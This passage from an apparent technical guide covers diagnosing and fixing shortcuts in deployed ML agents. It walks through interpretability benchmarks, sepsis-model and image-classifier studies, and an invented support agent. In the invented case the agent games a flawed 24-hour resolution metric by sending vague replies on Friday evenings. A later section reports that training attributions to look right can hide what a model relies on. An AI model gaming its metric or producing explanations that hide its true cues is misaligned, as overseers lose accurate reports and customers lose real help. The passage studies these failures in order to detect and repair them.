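| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the explanations were true, reading them worked better than any other method, but when they were false, it was slightly worse than having no explanation. The two attribution methods helped in every column, and none of the other internal methods improved on the examples alone by more than half a percentage point. Each figure has a 90% interval of about ±2 points, so the small differences between methods mean little.

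Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what any internal method can add. Let I be the information that the method's output gives about the model's decision on a new case, beyond what the examples and the explanation already give. Then, for the best possible use of the output,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

with I measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the explanation and examples already reveal the whole rule, I is zero and no method can improve the predictions. A method that raises the best possible accuracy by 5 percentage points must add at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats.

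Attribution helped more with finding the right fields than with finding the whole rule. The researchers scored each written rule on whether it named the correct fields, deducting points for missing or wrong fields. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%, a much larger gain than in the predictions. When the rule used four fields, relevance patching improved the predictions only from 57.2% to 60.8%. The predictions improved less because a field's importance doesn't show the value at which the decision changes.

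The researchers also investigated why the other methods failed. Whether the rule used a field explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, while the field's identity explained 3%. For the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a network into the words they would produce, whether the rule used a field explained 2% of the variation and the field's identity explained 47%. The logit lens mostly reflected what was in the input, whether or not the model used it. The attribution maps in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiments had a similar fault.

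This is more encouraging for attribution than the image experiments, but the task was also easier because the fields had names, only a few mattered, and attribution did not have to deal with individual pixels.

Knowing what kind of rule to look for helped almost as much as looking inside the model. Zhong and colleagues included a simple program that used only the ten examples and the fact that each rule was a decision tree, with no information about the model's internals. It generated trees that fitted the examples and took a majority vote. Its predictions were correct 77.1% of the time for models with no explanations and 78.5% of the time for models with false ones. People who diagnose an agent rarely know what form its strategy takes, but they can often narrow down the possibilities.

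More examples also reduce the need for internal methods. With only three examples, relevance patching improved predictions by about 10 percentage points for models with no explanations or false ones, and the advantage shrank as the number of examples rose. If an agent is easy to run repeatedly, collecting more of its decisions first makes sense. Attribution is more valuable when the agent is hard to run repeatedly or the interesting cases are rare.

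### Judging explanations by whether they help with repairs

AuditBench and Pando measure whether an investigator can describe or predict a model's behaviour. Developers usually also want to fix the agent. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose EvalXRL, a benchmark that would test this directly, but they have not yet published any results from it.

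A coding agent would receive a faulty agent, its source code and one explanation method, and try to repair the fault. The planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5 °C too high, an agent that gives too little weight to future rewards, and rewards that an agent can exploit. If P is the agent's performance, the repair score is

(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

where P_clean is the performance of an agent that never had the fault. Suppose the faulty agent scores 20 and the clean one 100. If the coding agent raises the score to 80 with saliency maps, the repair score is 60/80 = 0.75. If it reaches 60 without any explanations, the repair score is 0.50, so the maps contributed 0.25. Another coding agent would receive a plain description of the fault, to show how much of the difficulty lies in finding the fault and how much in fixing it.

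Earlier studies suggest that results will be mixed. Rachum and colleagues cite an experiment by Olson and colleagues (2021) with a Space Invaders agent that could not see the position of its own ship. When non-experts saw how small changes to the screen would alter the agent's actions, their success rate at identifying the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. But in a 2023 study by Mills and colleagues, in which a language model was used to predict another model's behaviour, none of the explanation methods did better than giving no explanation.

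Rachum and colleagues predict that an explanation method will make the repairs worse for at least one fault. They expect this to happen when the explanation correctly reports a symptom rather than the cause, which would mislead the coding agent. Their list of faults is artificial, and a method that helps a language model may not help a person. A development team can run a small version of the test on its own system by planting a fault similar to the one it suspects. Some colleagues then look for the fault with the explanations and others without, and the team compares how well the repaired agents perform.

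## Combining the results and deciding what to do with a deployed agent

An invented case shows how the checks fit together. A European company sells backup software and accounting software to small businesses. Its agent reads each support ticket and either sends one of 60 standard replies or passes the ticket to staff. The agent's score is the share of all tickets that it answers itself and that customers don't reopen within 24 hours. It scored 88% on 2,000 tickets from January to March. In July, a support manager looks at the attributions and finds that the time of submission ranks first in 35% of tickets, ahead of the customer's description of the problem.

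### How one cue fits four causes

| Cause | How the time of submission could come to rank first |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful explanation | The agent receives the time as minutes since midnight, and the attribution method multiplies by the distance from a baseline of zero. A ticket sent at 11 pm gets a large attribution even if the agent hardly uses the time. |
| Metric flaw | Customers who write on Friday evening read the reply on Monday, too late for a reopened ticket to count. A vague reply therefore earns a point, while passing the ticket to staff earns nothing. |
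| Shortcut | In the test months, nearly all customers for the backup software were in New Zealand, where the afternoon is night in Europe. The ticket form doesn't ask which product the customer has, so the agent guesses it from the hour. |
| Valid unfamiliar correlation | The company's storage servers restart at 2 am and interrupt any backup then running. The software files a ticket automatically, and running the backup again solves the problem. The support staff work by day and never noticed. |

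All four are reasonable, and the attributions would look much the same in each case.

### What the checks find

The company recomputes the attributions with random weights, and time ranks first in 11% of tickets, as expected by chance with nine inputs. With the trained weights, time ranks first in 35% of tickets when the baseline is midnight and 33% when it is noon. The attribution method is therefore not producing the pattern by itself.

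Next, the company takes 200 tickets in which time ranked first and changes the time to 11 am on a Wednesday. The agent's reply changes in 124 of them. When the company changes the ticket number instead, the reply changes in 6, so time probably decides the reply in about 118 of the 200 tickets. In the others, the attribution may be wrong, or time may only affect how confident the agent is.

Most of the changed replies belong to two groups. On Friday evenings, the agent tells customers to restart the program, although it would pass the same tickets to staff on a Wednesday. Between midnight and 6 am, it tells them to run their backup again.

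Before the company had the agent, customers got an automatic acknowledgement and then waited for staff. Records from that time show that 91% of customers who wrote on Friday evening sent nothing more within 24 hours, compared with 35% at other times. An agent that only acknowledged tickets would therefore have scored 91% on Friday evenings.

Reviewers then check whether the agent solved the problem in 200 tickets from each period of the week in the test months, and in another 200 from each period in July.

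| Time of submission | Share of tickets | Score in the test | Solved in the test | Solved in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday evening | 10% | 98% | 46% | 46% |
| Midnight to 6 am | 20% | 90% | 88% | 53% |
| Any other time | 70% | 86% | 84% | 84% |
| All | 100% | 88% | 81% | 74% |

The 14-point loss splits into a metric gap of 0.88 − 0.81 = 0.07 and a conditions gap of 0.81 − 0.74 = 0.07. Friday evenings account for 5.2 points of the metric gap. Night tickets account for the whole conditions gap, since they make up 20% of tickets and the score on them falls by 35 points, which lowers the overall score by 7. With 200 tickets in each sample, the 95% interval for the fall at night is about 35 ± 8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The agent uses the same cue in two ways, and each use has a different fault.

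### Two causes left standing

The company sorts the 200 night tickets from July by product. The agent solved 86 of the 100 about backups, but only 20 of the 100 about accounting. The company started selling its accounting software in New Zealand in May, and the agent was telling many of those customers to run a backup again. The agent is clearly using the hour as a shortcut for these customers.

The backup tickets are harder to interpret. The agent may use the hour only to guess the product, which happens to work for these customers, or it may have learned that backups fail at 2 am. Nearly all the night tickets about backups come from New Zealand, so we would expect the same success rate either way.

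Tickets from European customers could help distinguish the two causes, because these customers' ordinary tickets arrive by day. But they sent only eight night tickets about backups in July. Rerunning the backup was the right answer for five of the eight, compared with 30% of backup tickets sent by day. The 95% confidence interval for five out of eight is 24% to 91%, which includes 30%, so the company can't rule out either cause.

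Waiting for more tickets would take months. Moving the restart from 2 am to 4 am on a random half of the servers would be quicker. If restarts cause the failures, tickets from customers on those servers should start to arrive two hours later.

In the meantime, the company can take a step that makes sense under either cause, such as adding a question about the product to the ticket form. Staff can then take the accounting tickets that arrive at night, while the agent keeps the backup tickets, which it handles well, whatever the reason.

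### When to withdraw the agent before the cause is known

The decision to withdraw an agent depends on how often it fails and how much a failure costs, and the company can estimate both without knowing the cause. Let s be the share of tickets the agent solves, U the cost of an unsolved ticket and H the cost of having staff answer it from the start. Ignoring the small cost of running the agent, staff are cheaper when

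(1 − s) · U > H

Suppose H is €6 and U, which covers the later work by staff and the customers who leave, is €15. The agent is then worth using only where it solves at least 60% of tickets.

| Tickets | Solved | Expected cost with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Friday evening | 46% | €8.10 |
| Night, accounting | 20% | €12.00 |
| Night, backup | 86% | €2.10 |
| Any other time | 84% | €2.40 |

The company should take the agent off the first two groups immediately. If it had looked only at the average over all tickets, €3.90, it would have had reason to leave the agent in place everywhere.

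Rare but serious failures can change the decision. If one wrong reply in 200 about backups makes a customer lose data worth €5,000, that adds €25 to U. The expected cost for night backup tickets becomes 0.14 × €40 = €5.60, just under the €6 for staff. It would exceed €6 if the success rate were 84% instead of 86%, and a sample of 100 tickets is too small to distinguish the two rates. When the possible harm is this large, it makes sense to withdraw the agent until better figures are available. The same applies when nobody can measure the outcome soon enough to notice the harm.

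In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives two possible explanations. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, or the alerts may have been accurate but disruptive, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. The hospital did not need to know which explanation was right before pausing the alerts, because nurses couldn't cope with them in either case.

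A withdrawn agent can keep drafting replies without sending them. Comparing its drafts with the staff's replies provides the evidence still missing from the diagnosis, at no risk to customers.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful explanation | Replace the attribution method and leave the agent alone | Repeat the tests with random weights and altered cues |
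| Metric flaw | Change the metric, rescore the old runs and retrain the agent | Compare the new metric with the outcome where the old one failed |
| Shortcut | Retrain the agent, hide the cue from it or restrict where people use it | Test on new cases in which the cue points to the wrong answer |
| Valid unfamiliar correlation | Keep the agent | Watch whether the cue still predicts success |

A fix for the wrong cause can do damage. For example, if the night cue is valid, hiding the time would make the agent worse at recognising failed backups.

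### Repairing the metric

Real support products use metrics similar to the invented one. SparrowDesk counts a conversation as resolved by its AI agent, and bills for it, if the customer leaves without replying and nothing more happens for 24 hours. The help page for Fin, Intercom's AI agent, also treats 24 hours of silence as an "assumed resolution". According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom deducts the resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, but a frustrated customer who simply leaves still counts as a success. Zendesk waits 72 hours and uses an AI evaluation to confirm that the answer was relevant.

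A 72-hour window would help the invented company, because a ticket from Friday evening could still count as reopened on Monday. The company can test this on its old records without running the agent again. Suppose the Friday score falls from 98% to 55%, the score at other times falls from 86% to 85%, and the night score stays at 90%. The overall score would then be 83%, only 2 points above the share of tickets the agent actually solved. The remaining gap probably comes from customers who gave up.

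Rescoring does not change the agent, which will keep sending vague replies on Fridays until the company retrains it with the new metric. Scores from before and after the metric change are also not comparable. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* warns customers that their resolution rate may rise because Zendesk is changing what it counts.

How a score is defined can change it a lot. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest prediction before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction. So it makes sense to score the old agent with both definitions before judging whether a new agent is better.

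### Removing a shortcut

Retraining works best with examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) tested this on an image classifier that had learned to rely on a small marker. Adding the marker to images changed 33.5% of the classifier's answers, compared with 1.2% for a classifier that had not learned the shortcut. An update with counterexamples aimed at the marker made the shortcut much weaker but did not remove it. The share of changed answers fell to about 10%, and accuracy on cars, the affected category, rose from 48.3% to 80.5%.

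Retraining on examples that merely lack the cue may achieve little. In *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) retrained a classifier of skin lesions on images without the coloured patches that it had learned to use. It became more accurate on clean images, but its accuracy on images with patches hardly changed. Training the support agent on more tickets from office hours would probably fail in the same way, because those tickets contain no evidence about how to treat tickets sent at night. The agent needs accounting tickets sent at night and backup tickets sent by day.

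*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also found that ordinary fine-tuning only slightly reduced a model's reliance on planted patterns. Its method, which edits the trained model using a small set of cleaned examples, made the model's accuracy similar with and without the patterns.

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods under difficult conditions. In most of their data sets, there were only 800 training images, and just eight in each group where the cue pointed to the wrong answer. The methods were:

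- Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on equal numbers from every group
- Group DRO, which gives more weight in training to the groups with the largest errors
- P-ClArC, which removes the direction that represents the cue from the model's activations
- RR-ClArC, which penalises the model during training for responding to that direction
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which edits images until the model changes its answer, asks a teacher whether the right answer has changed too, and adds the image to the training data with its old label if it hasn't

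The table gives the average accuracy over all groups, in per cent, for four of the nine data sets.

| Task | Misleading cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Strength of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
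| Blond hair | Gender | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Tumour in a tissue slide | Colour cast | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine data sets, but it brought no gain on this version of the tissue slides. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. The experiments used a model trained on balanced data as the teacher instead of a human expert, so a team whose experts disagree or can't judge the edited images might get worse results. DFR was at a disadvantage because its developers recommend using fresh data, and Delzer and Bender had no extra data to give it.

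The other four methods need labels that show which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels by grouping attribution maps, the approach that had revealed the padding on the aeroplane pictures, but they got usable labels for only five of the nine data sets.

They also had only two validation images in each of the small groups, which made it hard to choose between corrected models, because a model that guesses gets both images right a quarter of the time. In some cases, the settings that looked best in validation were far from the best on the test data. The support company would therefore benefit from collecting a few hundred tickets in which hour and product don't match, and keeping half of them for testing.

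Hiding the cue avoids retraining. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) describes each input as a sum of simple patterns and removes the patterns behind the shortcut before the input reaches the model. This prevents the model from picking up the cue by another internal route. The support company could set the time on every ticket to the same value before the agent sees it. But the agent might still infer the hour from a greeting such as "good evening", so the company should repeat the review of night tickets afterwards.

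### Keeping the agent and watching the cue

If the company moves half of the restarts and the tickets do arrive two hours later, the night cue is valid for backup tickets and the company can keep it. Knowing why the cue works also lets the company predict when it will fail. If engineers permanently move the restart or stop it from interrupting backups, the company should test the agent again that week.

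To catch changes that nobody announces, reviewers can check 50 night tickets about backups each week. If the true success rate is 86%, they should find about 43 solved. An alarm set to go off when fewer than 38 are solved would do so by chance about once a year. If the success rate fell to 60%, the alarm would almost certainly go off within a week or two.

The overall success rate could also stay high for reasons unrelated to the cue, such as clearer tickets. To test whether the cue still helps, the company can hide the time in a random 5% of tickets. If the agent does equally well on those tickets, the cue no longer helps and there is little reason to keep relying on it.

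### Training the explanation to look right

A team may be tempted to treat the odd explanation as the fault and train the agent until the explanation looks sensible. The usual way is to add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ · (share of attribution outside the region people consider relevant)

The weight λ sets how much the explanation matters. The attribution then becomes a metric, and the agent can improve its attribution score without changing what it relies on.

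Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested how often this happens. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographs and added one of three misleading cues: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background matched to the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, the cue matched the right answer in 95% of training images. They then measured accuracy on images where the cue was random.

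| What the extra training changed | Largest average rise in attribution on the object | Largest average rise in accuracy with random cues |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation, by forcing attribution onto the object | 14 points | 1.6 points |
| The training data, for example by adding images of the object alone | Smaller | 4.8 points |

Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the same images with random cues, so both accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated. Images of the object alone helped most with the coloured square and with strongly misleading backgrounds. They helped less with the tint, because it also covers the object and remains when the object is cut out.

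The improvement in the maps was partly superficial. The researchers had used gradients as the explanation during training, and maps from related gradient methods improved most. Maps from occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which test the model in other ways, showed smaller and less consistent improvements.

In one case, combined training on images with the coloured square raised accuracy, made the network rely more on the object and moved the attribution onto it, but the maps became less faithful in removal tests. Dembinsky and colleagues think the explanation shifted towards the object more than the network's behaviour did. The original maps were more faithful because they highlighted the square, which the network was using.

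This doesn't rule out explanation-guided training. Dembinsky and colleagues cite work on finding crack tips in materials, where the target explanation came from the physics of the stress field, not people's impressions. They argue that penalties on the explanation can help when the target has a basis like this.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with brain scans. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, they trained a tumour-type classifier so that its Grad-CAM maps stayed consistent when they flipped or cropped the image.

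| Measure | Ordinary training | With the consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Maps whose highest point lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of attribution inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Faithfulness when restoring pixels (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Faithfulness when deleting pixels (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Faithfulness when removing regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

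The maps highlighted the tumour more often, but the faithfulness tests gave conflicting results on whether the maps had become more accurate. Akter and colleagues used one data set and one random starting point, so small differences could be due to chance. They also note that in this data set, anatomy and the choice of slice can reveal the tumour type without the tumour itself. A map that highlights other areas may therefore correctly show that the model relies on those cues, and training the model to highlight the tumour instead would hide the problem.

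The support company could penalise attribution to the time of submission in the same way. Its managers would then see attribution maps that highlight the customer's description, but the agent might still reply differently on Friday evenings. The company could check by repeating the test in which 124 of 200 replies changed.

### Shortcuts behind explanations that people approved

An agent can also keep a shortcut when its explanations are faithful and people have approved them. Linhardt and colleagues studied what happens when someone checks a model that others trained, using data that lack the misleading cue. A classifier that recognises horses by a copyright tag may also recognise the horses themselves. On pictures without tags, it gives correct answers and its maps highlight the horse, so the user approves it. It later labels a picture of a cat as a horse because the picture has a tag.

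In the support case, a manager who reviewed tickets only during office hours would see correct attributions on error messages and product names, but they would reveal nothing about what the agent does at night.

Linhardt and colleagues propose weakening whatever the approved examples did not use. In the simplest version, they multiply the activation aᵢ of each unit in the network by

cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ)

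where E is the average over the approved examples. With λ = 1, a unit with an average squared activation of 9 keeps 90% of its strength, while one with an average of 0.01 keeps about 1%. A unit that responds only to copyright tags would have almost no effect afterwards, even though nobody knew about the tags.

One test of this pruning used handwritten digits, with a small mark that had accompanied the digit 8 in training. When every digit had the mark, the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy, while the pruned networks lost almost none. On the skin lesions, a refined version of the method raised accuracy on images with coloured patches by more than 10 percentage points but did not remove the effect completely. No method helped on pictures of mountain bikes, where the cue was a grey frame.

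Pruning can weaken sound strategies for rare cases because it can't distinguish them from hidden shortcuts. If the approved tickets all came from office hours, pruning might weaken the agent's response to failed backups at 2 am. Linhardt and colleagues suggest accepting a loss of 1 to 5% in accuracy on clean data, but the right amount depends on how likely and how harmful a hidden shortcut would be.

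Checking a wider range of examples reduces the need for pruning. In the skin-lesion data, 1.5% of training images in the affected category had coloured patches. A random sample of 50 images from that category has a 47% chance (0.985⁵⁰) of containing none, and a sample of 200 has a 5% chance. Random sampling only helps if the data contain the cue, so the support company should draw tickets from every hour and day of the week, and include new products and countries as soon as sales begin.
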